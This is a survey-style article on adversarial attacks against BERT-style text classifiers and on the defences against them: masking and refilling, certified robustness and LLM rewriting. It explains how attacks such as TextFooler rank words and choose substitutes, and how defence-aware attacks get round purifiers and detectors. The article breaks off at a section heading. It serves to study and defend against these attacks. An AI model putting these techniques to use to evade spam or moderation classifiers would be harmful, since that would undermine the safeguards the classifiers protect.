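# Detecting Adversarial Text: Input Purification, Classifier Confidence and Manifold Methods Compared

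## Adversarial text and what a defence has to do

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort customer reviews into positive and negative or score online comments for toxicity. Many current classifiers build on BERT or RoBERTa, language models that learn general English from large collections of text and are then trained further on labelled examples of a single task. They often label more than 90% of texts correctly on standard tests, but a change of wording that a human reader would hardly notice can make them give the wrong label.

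In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT classifier rated the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence. The altered sentence is called an adversarial example, and the classifier it fools is called the victim classifier.

### The definition

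Write *f* for the victim classifier, *x* for the original text and *x\** for the altered one. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, count *x\** as an adversarial example when

*f*(*x\**) ≠ *f*(*x*), and *C*ᵢ(*x*, *x\**) = 1 for every *i* from 1 to *n*.

The first condition is that the label changes. Each *C*ᵢ in the second is a yes-or-no test on the pair of texts, such as whether they mean the same thing or whether the new one is still grammatical. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, add that the victim must have labelled *x* correctly. Otherwise a change that turned a wrong label into a right one would count as an attack.

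Most of the difficulty lies in the constraints that adversarial text must meet. In image classification, where this research began, an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, but a changed word is always visible. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore sort the possible constraints into four kinds: the new text should keep the meaning, keep the grammar, share most of its characters with the old text, and not look tampered with. An attack may impose only some of these. One that misspells words, for example, gives up correct spelling and relies on the reader to recognise the intended words.

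### How an attack finds its words

Most attacks in this literature change words or characters. Both kinds usually need only to submit texts to the victim model and read its labels and confidence scores, and they follow a similar routine. The attacker removes or hides each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It then works through the words, starting with those that caused the largest drops. For each word, it takes a list of substitutes, discards those that fail the constraint tests and submits the rest. If none changes the label, it keeps the substitute that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word.

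Five attacks recur in tests of defences, and they differ mainly in where the substitutes come from:

- TextFooler, by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, takes neighbours of the word in a set of embeddings (vectors that represent words) tuned to place synonyms close together.
- PWWS, by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, looks up synonyms in the lexical database WordNet and ranks the swaps by the word's importance and the damage each does.
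- BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, asks a masked language model, which is a model trained to predict words hidden from a sentence, for words that suit the context.
- BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, also uses a masked language model, but hides the word before asking, and can insert new words beside it.
- DeepWordBug, by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, misspells important words by swapping, replacing, deleting or adding a character, as in "Artsit" for "Artist".

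The misspellings work because a word-based classifier has a finite dictionary. "Artsit" is not in it, so the classifier treats the word as unknown and loses whatever evidence "Artist" supplied.

On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. Li and colleagues cut the same classifier's accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries. Much of the drop comes from ranking the words. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead, BERT's accuracy on a set of short film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

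The texts that attacks produce do not always satisfy the definition. Attack programs check meaning with automatic similarity scores, which accept many texts whose meaning has changed. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate how well the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. When the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds until judges agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset.

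Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators gave the expected sentiment for 90% to 96% of the original texts in three sets of reviews, but for only 79% to 83% of TextFooler's versions. Jin and colleagues report better agreement in their human study, 92% on short film reviews. Even so, some adversarial examples in the standard tests probably have a different true label from the original text, and a defence that fails to restore the original label for those examples has not clearly made a mistake.

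### Where the search stops

TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS all stop as soon as a substitution changes the victim's label, because each further change requires more queries and risks altering the text's meaning. The victim still classified the text correctly one substitution earlier, so the finished example tends to lie just across the decision boundary, the line at which two labels are equally probable, and to receive the wrong label with low confidence. TextFooler does not offset this when several substitutes succeed, because it chooses the one closest in meaning to the original rather than the one that produces the most confident wrong label.

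This is only a tendency, because changing a single word can move a text a long way, as "Spotless" did. The effect varies across the examples that Ren and colleagues print. Swapping "hilarious" for "uproarious" took one film review from 72% negative to 69% positive. Swapping "nuclear" for "atomic" took a news item from 74% science and technology to 87% world news, so the classifier was more confident in the wrong label than it had been in the right one.

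Several defences depend on attacks stopping early. Some look for low confidence. Others make a small change to the input and check whether the label or confidence changes, which works best when the text is just past the decision boundary. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly base *RTD-Guard*, a recent detector of the second kind, on the premise that attacks often push examples just past the boundary and that the resulting predictions are fragile. However, an attacker can keep searching and produce far-boundary adversarial examples, which the victim model mislabels with high confidence.

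### What a defence returns

One remedy is to retrain the victim classifier on adversarial examples, but Yoo and colleagues note that this usually lowers accuracy on normal text, and a customer who can only use a classifier through a company's interface cannot retrain it. Test-time defences leave the classifier unchanged and act on its inputs. They either return a label or flag the input as adversarial.

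Purification rewrites or reconstructs every input before classification, so that the victim model assigns an adversarial text the label it would have given the original. To the user, the system looks like an ordinary classifier. However, purification also alters clean texts and will degrade some of them.

A detector scores the text without changing it and flags the input as adversarial if the score passes a threshold. Somebody must then decide what to do with the flagged input. Yoo and colleagues favour discarding it. Their example is a company that mines reviews to learn about its customers. A review that an attacker has doctored doesn't reflect what customers think, so even a correct label for it may mislead. A spam filter or moderation system, however, must do something with every message. Its operator can send flagged inputs to a human reader or to a cleaning step, which Zhang, Zheng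 and colleagues (2023) list as the alternative to rejection in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*.

Defences against adversarial text fall into three families, each based on a different idea about how an attack can be recognised or undone. The first cleans or reconstructs the input with a language model, assuming that the attack depends on a few exact words and will fail if they are replaced. The second monitors the victim model's confidence and flags inputs on which it is low or unstable. The third uses embeddings of whole texts to measure or correct an input's distance from natural text, based on the conjecture that adversarial examples lie outside the region that natural texts occupy. These families overlap, since a detector can reconstruct a text just to check whether the victim model's prediction changes.

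### The measures

Purification is usually measured by clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the system labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to change them.

Accuracy under attack depends on how many queries the attacker may make. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), which presents a rewriting defence, therefore sets no limit on queries, and notes that the field has no agreed protocol. It also reports a figure slightly different from accuracy under attack, which is 100% minus the attack's success rate. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of texts correctly and the attack succeeds on 80% of those. Accuracy under attack is then 18%, while the paper's figure is 20%.

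Detectors need other measures because they separate adversarial inputs from clean ones instead of labelling them. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. AUC covers all thresholds, but a working system must use one. TPR at 10% FPR (true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate) is the share of adversarial inputs the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of clean ones.

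F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are adversarial, and recall, which is the same thing as TPR. Yin and colleagues test on equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. With that balance and the false positive rate fixed at 10%, F1 carries no extra information, because

F1 = 2 × TPR / (TPR + 1.1).

Yoo and colleagues' detector, for example, reached a TPR of 96.6% against TextFooler on IMDB with BERT as the victim model. The formula gives an F1 of 93.5%, which matches their reported figure.

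Test sets with equal numbers of adversarial and clean texts make every detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be if attacks were rare. If one input in a hundred were adversarial, a detector that catches about 97% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean texts would flag about 97 attacks and 990 clean texts in every 10,000 inputs, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

AUC and accuracy under attack are both percentages, but they cannot be compared directly. A detector with an AUC of 50% is useless, whereas an accuracy under attack of 50% on IMDB would be a great improvement on the 13.6% that an undefended BERT achieves against TextFooler. AUC usually measures how well a detector separates clean texts from successful attacks, so a detector can score 100% without labelling any text correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of texts labelled correctly, including those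 on which the attack failed. Putting a detector and a purifier on one scale would require fixing the detector's threshold, deciding how to handle flagged inputs and counting the outcomes for all incoming texts.

### Static and defence-aware attacks

The figures also depend on which system the attacker targeted. In a static attack, the attacker targets the undefended classifier, and the experimenter then runs the defence on the finished texts. This is convenient because the texts can be reused. Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to generate 5,000 adversarial reviews with one attack on IMDB, so they made their examples in advance and released them as a benchmark. But a static attacker never tests the texts against the defence and has no reason to try to evade it.

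A defence-aware attack targets the classifier and its defence together. If the defence is a purifier, the attacker may only have to query the combined system, since the search will then discard any substitution that the purifier undoes. Tests of this kind often also report the number of queries. *GenFighter* (2024), another defence that removes attacks from the text, treats a higher count as a sign of a stronger defence. If the defence is a detector, the attacker must also keep the detector's score below the threshold while changing the label.

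Papers use the term "targeted" differently. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) uses it for examples aimed at one particular model, and uses "static" for examples made without a particular model in mind. Morris and colleagues call an attack targeted when it seeks one particular wrong label.

The tests are also limited by the age of their attacks. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) points out that TextAttack, the software library most of these experiments use, contains only attacks from before 2021. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of how well a defence handles newer attacks.

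### The test texts

Most of the evidence comes from five datasets. The lengths below are medians from Yoo and colleagues, except those for SNLI, which are averages from Li and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 161 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 2 | 152 |
| AG News | Topic of news items | 4 | 44 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 2 | 16 |
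| SNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | 3 | 18 and 8 |

Text length matters a good deal because changing even a few words in a short text leaves a defence little unaltered context to work with. Two changed words in an SST-2 sentence are an eighth of the text. Yoo and colleagues found that every detector they tried did worse on SST-2, and they suspect that its short sentences are the reason.

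A particular problem with SNLI is that near-synonyms can change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a first sentence about a kid in a red hat who is running. "A kid is running" follows from that sentence but "A girl is running" does not, so a classifier is right to change its label when "girl" replaces "kid".

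## Purifying a text by hiding words and filling them in again

Purification started as a defence for image classifiers. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained a generator on unaltered pictures. A generator is a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic image. For each new picture, their program searches for the list of numbers whose output comes closest to it, and gives the classifier that output instead. The generator has only learned to make ordinary pictures, so its closest match should lack most of what an attacker added.

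Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model, a network that removes random noise from an image step by step. They add noise to the incoming image, which obscures the attacker's small changes, and then run the model to remove the noise. Too little noise leaves the attack effective, while too much also erases the object that the classifier should recognise. The early results looked very strong, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that later tests found them overestimated.

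Noise can't change a word slightly, the way it can change the brightness of a pixel. The nearest equivalent to adding noise to an image is to hide some of the words in a text and have a masked language model such as BERT fill the gaps.

### Mask, refill and average

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, built a text defence on this idea. It treats every input the same way:

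1. Make *N* copies of the text. Li, Song and Qiu use ten.
2. Put masks at random places in each copy, some in place of a word and some between two words.
3. Have a masked language model fill every mask with a word that fits the context.
4. Run the classifier on each refilled copy to get a probability for every label.
5. Average the probabilities over the copies and return the label with the highest average.

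If *x̂*ᵢ is the *i*-th refilled copy and *F* is the classifier, the output is

*S*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ softmax(*F*(*x̂*ᵢ)),

where softmax is the function that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities.

In the attacked sentence "Spotless performance by the actor", masking "Spotless" leaves the language model with only "performance by the actor" as context. The model may well fill the gap with a more common word such as "great", which the classifier handles correctly. Inserting a mask between two words removes nothing, but the word the model adds changes the context in which the classifier processes the neighbouring words.

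The defender doesn't know which words the attacker changed, so the method masks words at random, and most copies keep at least one altered word. Suppose the attacker has changed three words and the method masks each word independently with a probability of 30%. (Li, Song and Qiu do not give their masking rate, but a later version of the method uses 30%.) The masks then cover all three altered words in 0.3³ = 2.7% of copies. They cover at least one in 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of copies and exactly one, the most common case, in 44.1%.

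The method therefore relies on one disruption often being enough to restore the correct label. This is plausible for an attack that stops just past the decision boundary. In preliminary experiments for *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that masking a few words of an adversarial example often brought back the correct label. It is less plausible when the attacker queries the defended system, because the search then continues until the average over the copies changes. Li, Song and Qiu used this harder setting for their attacks.

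### The training behind the reported figures

The procedure above would work with any classifier and any masked language model. Li, Song and Qiu mainly report a system in which a single BERT both classifies the text and fills in the masked words, and they train it on both tasks together. The classification loss covers the clean text and its masked version, so the model learns to label texts with gaps in them. A second loss measures how well it recovers the original words from the masked version.

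They then add adversarial training. At each step, a program computes a small shift in the embeddings of the masked text that makes both tasks harder, and the model must still recover the words and the label. These shifts do not correspond to real synonyms, so the training does not require knowing the attacker's word list. Because the training changes the classifier, someone who can only reach a classifier through a company's interface could use the five steps but not the full system. Li, Song and Qiu acknowledge that the full system is not plug-and-play.

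They tested it on 1,000 texts per dataset. The number after each attack below is its number of candidate substitutes per word.

| Accuracy of BERT (%) | IMDB, undefended | IMDB, purified | AG News, undefended | AG News, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.1 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.6 |
| TextFooler, 12 | 20.4 | 81.5 | 32.8 | 61.5 |
| TextFooler, 50 | 2.8 | 51.0 | 19.4 | 34.9 |
| BERT-Attack, 12 | 18.5 | 76.7 | 34.3 | 49.7 |
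| BERT-Attack, 48 | 3.2 | 44.5 | 14.1 | 22.5 |

Purification lowers accuracy on clean text only slightly, by 1.1 points on IMDB and 1.4 on AG News. TextFooler with 50 candidates still makes the system mislabel about 45% of the IMDB reviews it would otherwise have labelled correctly. On AG News, where the texts are much shorter, the figure is more than 60%.

Li, Song and Qiu consider the tests with 12 candidates more meaningful, since a list of 50 includes many words that are not really synonyms. Their view has some support, because human judges often found that TextFooler had changed the meaning. But an attacker can still use the longer list, and nobody has checked how many of the successful attacks in these tests kept the meaning of the text.

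A smaller experiment, on 100 IMDB reviews with 12 candidates, separates the effect of purification from that of training. TextFooler reduced the undefended BERT to 10% accuracy. Adding purification to an ordinary classifier raised this to 72%, joint training to 76% and adversarial training to 86%. Most of the gain on IMDB therefore comes from purification, which anyone can add to an existing classifier.

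Making several copies was essential. With one copy instead of ten, purification alone reached only 20%, and even the adversarially trained system fell to 63%. A likely reason is that the masks are random and the attacker submits hundreds of queries. A single unlucky refill can produce a wrong label, and one wrong label is enough for the attack to succeed, whereas an average over ten copies varies much less. Using more than ten copies did not help further. Li, Song and Qiu suspect that a smoother average makes it easier for the attack to detect the small effect of each substitution.

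One of their examples shows how little of the original text comes back. The review begins with the writer's "common logical sense to know that oil can not last forever". A few substitutions cut undefended BERT's probability for the correct label, positive, from 93.2% to 38.3%. Against the system with purification, TextFooler changed far more words, producing phrases such as "the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless", but the probability was still 80.1%.

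In one refilled copy the language model restored "common" and "forever", but in the others most of the substitutes remained. The defence kept the label without recovering the original text. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports something similar for image purifiers, which mostly weaken an attacker's changes and rarely reverse them.

### MaskPure and the effect of voting

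Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, kept the mask-and-refill procedure but used two separate models. The classifier is an ordinary BERT with no adversarial training. The filler is a second BERT, which they trained further to fill in masked words from the same dataset so that its guesses would resemble the classifier's training texts. They suspected that training one model on both tasks holds it back because the tasks compete. Their tests used 11 copies and a masking rate of 30%.

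They also tried three ways of combining the results. Suppose that there are two labels and that five copies receive the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), (0.76, 0.24), (1, 0), (0.81, 0.19) and (0.16, 0.84).

- Averaging gives (0.726, 0.274).
- Counting votes gives (0.8, 0.2), because four of the five copies favour the first label.
- Giving everything to the winner of the vote produces (1, 0).

All three rules choose the first label here. They differ in what the attacker sees, and this had a large effect on the results. On 1,000 AG News texts, accuracy under attack was as follows:

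| Combining rule | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, 50 | TextFooler, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.1 | 16.5 | 29.5 |
| Average | 68.9 | 53.5 | 63.9 |
| Share of votes | 79.2 | 69.3 | 76.3 |
| Winner takes all | 87.8 | 84.0 | 85.8 |

Accuracy on clean text stayed within half a percentage point of the undefended model's 95.9%. These were the first tests of this kind of purification against misspellings, and it worked about as well against them as against synonyms.

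The 30-point difference between averaging and winner-takes-all under TextFooler with 50 candidates comes from how the attack searches, not from purification, since the refilled texts come from the same process under every rule. TextFooler uses changes in confidence to choose which words to replace and which substitutes to use. If the system always returns (1, 0) until the majority flips, there are no changes in confidence to guide the search.

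An earlier experiment had already shown the problem. The defence RanMASK masks words at random but does not refill them. It trains the classifier to read texts with gaps and takes a vote over many masked copies. In a preprint, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested a version that masks only 5% of the words, about two in a typical news item. TextFooler reduced this version's accuracy on AG News to 68.6% when the defence returned vote shares, but to 13.2% when it returned averaged scores. Undefended BERT scored 5.6% under the same attack. Hiding two words in forty removes very little of an attack, so nearly all of the apparent robustness came from the voting.

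With 90% masking, the gap almost closed, with 51.9% for votes and 47.3% for averages. The preprint recommends averaged scores for any test of how well a defence works. It points out that voting forces the attacker to switch to existing methods that need only the label. A company could also hide its confidence scores without purifying anything.

MaskPure's improvement on Li, Song and Qiu's earlier system is much less clear when judged by averages. On AG News, MaskPure scored 53.5% against their 34.9% with 50 candidates, but the two were nearly equal with 12 candidates, at 63.9% and 61.5%. On IMDB with 12 candidates, MaskPure scored 73.0%, below their 81.5%. That test used only 100 reviews, so MaskPure's score has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

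The 73.0% is also almost the same as the 72% that Li, Song and Qiu got from purification alone. With joint training, they got a slightly higher 76%. On this evidence, the separate filler may help on news, but there's no sign that it helps on film reviews. The figures that Gietz and Kalita emphasise, 82.0% on IMDB and 85.8% on AG News, come from the winner-takes-all rule.

### A guarantee, and the masking rate it needs

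Unlike most defences, random masking makes it possible in principle to prove that no replacement of a given number of words will change the label. Zeng and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for RanMASK, and Gietz and Kalita adapted it to MaskPure.

Let the text have *h* words, of which *k* remain visible after masking, and let the attacker replace any *d* of them. Write *p* for the share of all possible masked copies of the original text that the classifier labels correctly after refilling. The argument has four steps:

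1. Pick one set of visible positions. If it contains none of the changed words, the original and the altered text are identical after masking. The filler then returns the same words for both, provided that it involves no randomness of its own, and the classifier gives the same label.
2. The attack can therefore only affect copies in which at least one changed word is visible. Their share is Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.
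3. Let β be the share of those copies that the classifier labels correctly for the original text. In the worst case the attacker spoils every one of them, which leaves a correct share of at least *p* − βΔ.
4. If *p* − βΔ is greater than 0.5, the correct label still wins the vote.

There are too many possible copies to run the classifier on all of them, so Zeng and colleagues estimate *p* from 5,000 random ones and use a lower limit on *p* that holds with 95% confidence. They also set β equal to *p* because the two were very close in their data. The bound then becomes *p* × C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*).

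When MaskPure masks 30% of a 40-word text with one changed word, 28 words stay visible, so the changed word is visible in 28/40 = 70% of copies. The bound is then 0.3*p*, which cannot exceed 0.3 even if the classifier labels every copy of the original correctly. MaskPure as tested against TextFooler therefore has no guarantee against even one changed word. In general, a guarantee against one replacement requires masking more than half of the text.

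The published tables seem to contradict this. For AG News, they give the number of changed words against which the method can certify more than half of the texts. The second column below shows the maximum the formula allows for a 40-word text, assuming the classifier never errs on copies of the original.

| Masking rate | Most the formula allows | Listed for RanMASK | Listed for MaskPure |
|---|---|---|---|
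| 30% | 0 | not listed | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 3 | 3 | not listed |
| 90% | 6 | 5 | not listed |

The procedure printed in the RanMASK paper may explain this. It starts at *d* = 0, adds one each time the condition holds, and returns *d* at the first failure, which is the smallest number of changes it could not certify. If the actual program does the same, every entry is one too high and an entry of 1 means no protection. A rerun of RanMASK in *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) fits this reading, with a median of two words at 80% masking where the original table has three.

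The best-known claim for RanMASK is that it can certify more than half of AG News texts against any change of five words. This depends on masking 90% or 95% of each text. At 90%, the classifier sees four words of a forty-word text. It still labels 91.1% of news items correctly, compared with 96.2% at 40% masking, because a few words often reveal the topic. If the entries are one too high, the certificate covers four words instead of five.

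Setting β equal to *p* is also optimistic. Zeng and colleagues compared β and *p* when the changed positions were chosen at random, but an attacker targets the words the label depends on. When such a word is visible, the classifier is right more often than usual, so β is larger than *p* and the true bound is lower. Setting β to 1 gives a bound that holds whichever words the attacker picks. For five changes to a 40-word text at 90% masking, this raises the required *p* from about 87% to 93%.

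The guarantee also covers only replacements. Huang and colleagues point out that a single inserted word voids it, and some attacks, such as BAE, do insert words. Their method deletes words at random instead of masking them, which yields guarantees against insertions and deletions too. It requires a classifier trained on texts with missing words. On IMDB, it lowered accuracy on clean texts from 93.5% to 88.3% for a median guarantee of two edits.

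### Where refilling fails

The filler produces a likely word, which may not have the same meaning as the hidden one. In Li, Song and Qiu's example, the reviewer's complaint about running out of space on powerboards (sockets for plugs) became a remark about "power skateboards" in one copy and "working out of bed" in another. Neither change affects a sentiment classifier much. But if a mask covers "Spotless" in "Spotless performance by the actor", the remaining words fit "poor" as well as "great", and the filler has no access to the correct label to help it choose.

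The context may mislead the model that fills in the masked words. If a review lists a slow start and a clumsy script before calling the ending wonderful, the model may replace a masked "wonderful" with another complaint. Any of an attacker's substitutes left unmasked are also part of the context, so they can influence the words filled in around them. Averaging over copies helps when such errors are scattered, but not when most copies are wrong in the same direction.

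Masking is more likely to remove a text's sentiment than its topic, because sentiment can depend on one or two words. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an otherwise neutral text whose only positive word is "love". Most masked copies keep that word only if the masking rate is below 50%, but a certificate against one changed word requires a rate above 50%. This conflict is unavoidable, because a classifier that reads such a text correctly has to change its answer when someone changes that word. On SST-2, RanMASK's accuracy on clean sentences fell from 92.4% at 30% masking to 81.4% at 80%, and at 90% it was no better than guessing.

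At 30% masking on SST-2, however, RanMASK offered little protection. Under attack by TextFooler, its accuracy was 8.9% with averaging and 12.9% with voting, compared with 5.4% for the undefended RoBERTa. Zeng and colleagues improved on this by making improbable words more likely to be masked, instead of choosing masks uniformly at random. They used a language model to estimate how probable each word was in its place, on the theory that a substitute usually fits its sentence less well than the original word did. Accuracy with voting rose to 23.4%, while clean accuracy dropped by about two points. Accuracy under attack was still low, but the gain suggests that targeting improbable words is worthwhile when a sentence has only 16 words.

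Purification also takes more compute at run time. With ten copies, each input needs ten passes through the filler and ten through the classifier, while the undefended system needs only one classifier pass. The certificates take far more compute because they require thousands of copies per text.

### Later versions

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, survey diffusion methods in attack and defence, and call Li, Song and Qiu's method "diffusion-adjacent". The method damages and restores the text once, whereas a diffusion model works through many small steps. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat it as the forerunner of MaskPure and of DiffuseDef, which removes noise from the classifier's internal vectors instead of from the words. They also credit it with tests on DeepWordBug, Yelp and SST-2 that Li, Song and Qiu did not run. Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the same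 masking and refilling to detect adversarial text instead of choosing a label.

The survey found no test of these text defences by an attacker who computes gradients through the purifier to calculate how each change to the input would affect the final output. TextFooler did query the defended systems in the experiments above, so those tests were not static. But it was designed for classifiers that give the same answer every time, and it does not account for random masks. An attacker could account for them by, for instance, submitting each candidate several times and averaging the scores.

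Other papers apply random masking in new settings. *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to models that rank documents, where an attacker wants to raise a page's rank. *CluCERT* (2025) uses it to certify large language models and replaces the masked words with others of similar meaning, which should change the text's meaning less than filling the gaps freely.

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) uses no separate model to fill in the masked words. Instead, it prompts the large language model that classifies the text to first complete it fluently and without changing its meaning, so the method needs no training and no access to the model's parameters. Like BERT, however, the model has too little context to infer the missing words when the masks cover most of a text. The follow-up, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*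 (2024), therefore fills in words only at low masking rates. At high rates it deletes the masked words, which gave much better results than filling them in.

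## Rewriting and screening inputs with a large language model

A large language model can also purify a text without masks, by rewriting the whole input. The defender then passes only the rewrite to the victim classifier. For example, the model might rewrite "Spotless performance by the actor" as "The actor performed superbly". A rewrite usually replaces many words, so the defender doesn't need to know which ones the attacker changed. The model also tends to choose common wording, which is closer to the texts the classifier was trained on.

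A masked language model can alter only the hidden words, but a model that rewrites freely can also drop a clause, soften an opinion or add a detail. The result therefore depends heavily on the instructions and the information they contain.

### The correct label in the prompt

In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to rewrite news items and film reviews that they had attacked with TextFooler. On AG News, with 50 candidate replacements per word, they report that BERT's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 81.3%. Li, Song and Qiu's mask-and-refill method had reached 34.9% with the same number of candidates.

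The prompt asks GPT-3.5 to act as a teacher marking a quiz. It supplies four things:

- the altered text
- the list of possible categories
- the wrong label that the classifier gave
- the correct label

GPT-3.5 must then write a sentence with the same meaning that the classifier will place under the correct label.

A real defender does not know the correct label and uses the classifier to find it. If GPT-3.5 is given the label "business", it can add words that point to business, regardless of what the altered text contained. The 81.3% therefore measures how often GPT-3.5 can write a sentence that BERT assigns to a category chosen in advance, not how often the system would find the right category by itself.

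Naming the wrong label in the prompt also identifies the right one on IMDB, which has only two labels, and rules out one of four on AG News. The prompt also states that an attack has caused a misclassification, which the defender could not know either. That would be false for most inputs in ordinary use, which are unaltered and correctly labelled.

Moraffah and colleagues tried two shorter prompts on the same AG News task:

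| Prompt | Contents | Accuracy of BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Altered text, categories, wrong label, correct label, instruction to fit the correct label | 81.3 |
| Reduced | The full prompt without the instruction to correct the label | 78.0 |
| Paraphrase | Altered text and a request to paraphrase it | 52.7 |

It is unclear whether the reduced prompt still contained the correct label, because Moraffah and colleagues printed only the full prompt, with the deleted passage highlighted in pink. They describe the deletion as removing an instruction, which would leave the line with the correct label in place. But they also take the 78% as evidence that the method works when nobody knows the correct label, which would be true only if that line were deleted too. *Systems and Methods for Adversarial Text Purification via Large Language Models* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), a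 patent application for the method, again describes the deletion as removing an instruction. One of its claims lists the correct label among the prompt's contents, but that doesn't settle what the reduced prompt left out.

Even if the correct label was removed, the reduced prompt may still have included the wrong label and the statement that it was wrong. At best, the 78% shows that GPT-3.5 can repair a text when told that the classifier made a mistake. A detector could supply that warning, with some errors, but the experiment did not include one.

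A defender could copy only the procedure that produced the 52.7%, and its improvement over the 19.4% baseline is hard to judge. That baseline comes from Li, Song and Qiu, whose BERT labelled 92.0% of clean texts correctly, while Moraffah and colleagues' BERT labelled 95.1% correctly. Moraffah and colleagues also ran a static test, which is normally easier than the one Li, Song and Qiu used. The label does not explain the whole gap between 52.7% and 81.3%, because the paraphrase prompt also leaves out the categories and any mention of an attack. A prompt with the categories and a warning, but no labels, would have separated these effects.

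The results don't show what rewriting does to clean inputs. The 95.1% is BERT's accuracy on the original texts, before GPT-3.5 has touched them.

As with mask-and-refill, a rewrite can restore the correct label without restoring the original text. In one news item, TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". GPT-3.5 kept that phrase and rearranged the sentence around it, and BERT returned to the correct label, science, with 98% confidence. Another item reported that consumer prices had fallen as an earlier jump in energy costs reversed. The rewrite said prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs", which reverses the stated cause, yet BERT labelled it business with 99.9% confidence. A topic classifier can tolerate such an error, but a program that later extracts facts from the text should receive the original instead of the rewrite.

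### A rewriter trained on attacks

A year earlier, *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* had introduced a smaller rewriter, ATINTER, that needs no label when it is in use. It starts from T5, a language model that turns one text into another, and learns from pairs of texts:

1. TextFooler attacks a classifier on every text in the training set. The researchers keep the finished adversarial text and each intermediate version.
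2. T5 learns to turn every one of these versions back into the original.
3. T5 also trains on unaltered texts paired with themselves, so that it learns to leave clean inputs alone.

The intermediate versions matter because each substitution lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, even before the predicted label changes. The first step uses the training texts' labels to check whether the attack has succeeded. After training, the rewriter receives only the text.

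The rewriter barely lowered BERT's accuracy on clean inputs, from 92.4% to 92.0% on SST-2 and from 94.9% to 94.7% on AG News. Under TextFooler, the share of attacks that failed rose from 18.2% to 73.0% on AG News but only from 4.8% to 24.0% on SST-2, where the sentences are short. The attacker queried the rewriter and the classifier together, which made this test harder than Moraffah and colleagues'.

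How well this protection works against other attacks depends on how those attacks choose their words. Against BAE on SST-2 the improvement was negligible, from 33.9% to 34.2%. The researchers think this is probably because BAE takes its substitutes from a masked language model, while T5 was trained on TextFooler's synonyms. The same rewriter did protect a RoBERTa classifier that it had not been trained with, raising the figure from 5.0% to 25.1%. When the researchers applied it to AG News instead of film reviews, without retraining, the gain shrank to about 13 points, and it almost vanished on MNLI, a task like SNLI with more varied texts.

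Larger rewriters worked better. On SST-2, average accuracy under five attacks rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92%. The standard version, with 220 million parameters, took 95 milliseconds per text, including classification, compared with 22 milliseconds for SHIELD, a defence that retrains part of the classifier.

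### Three rewrites and a vote

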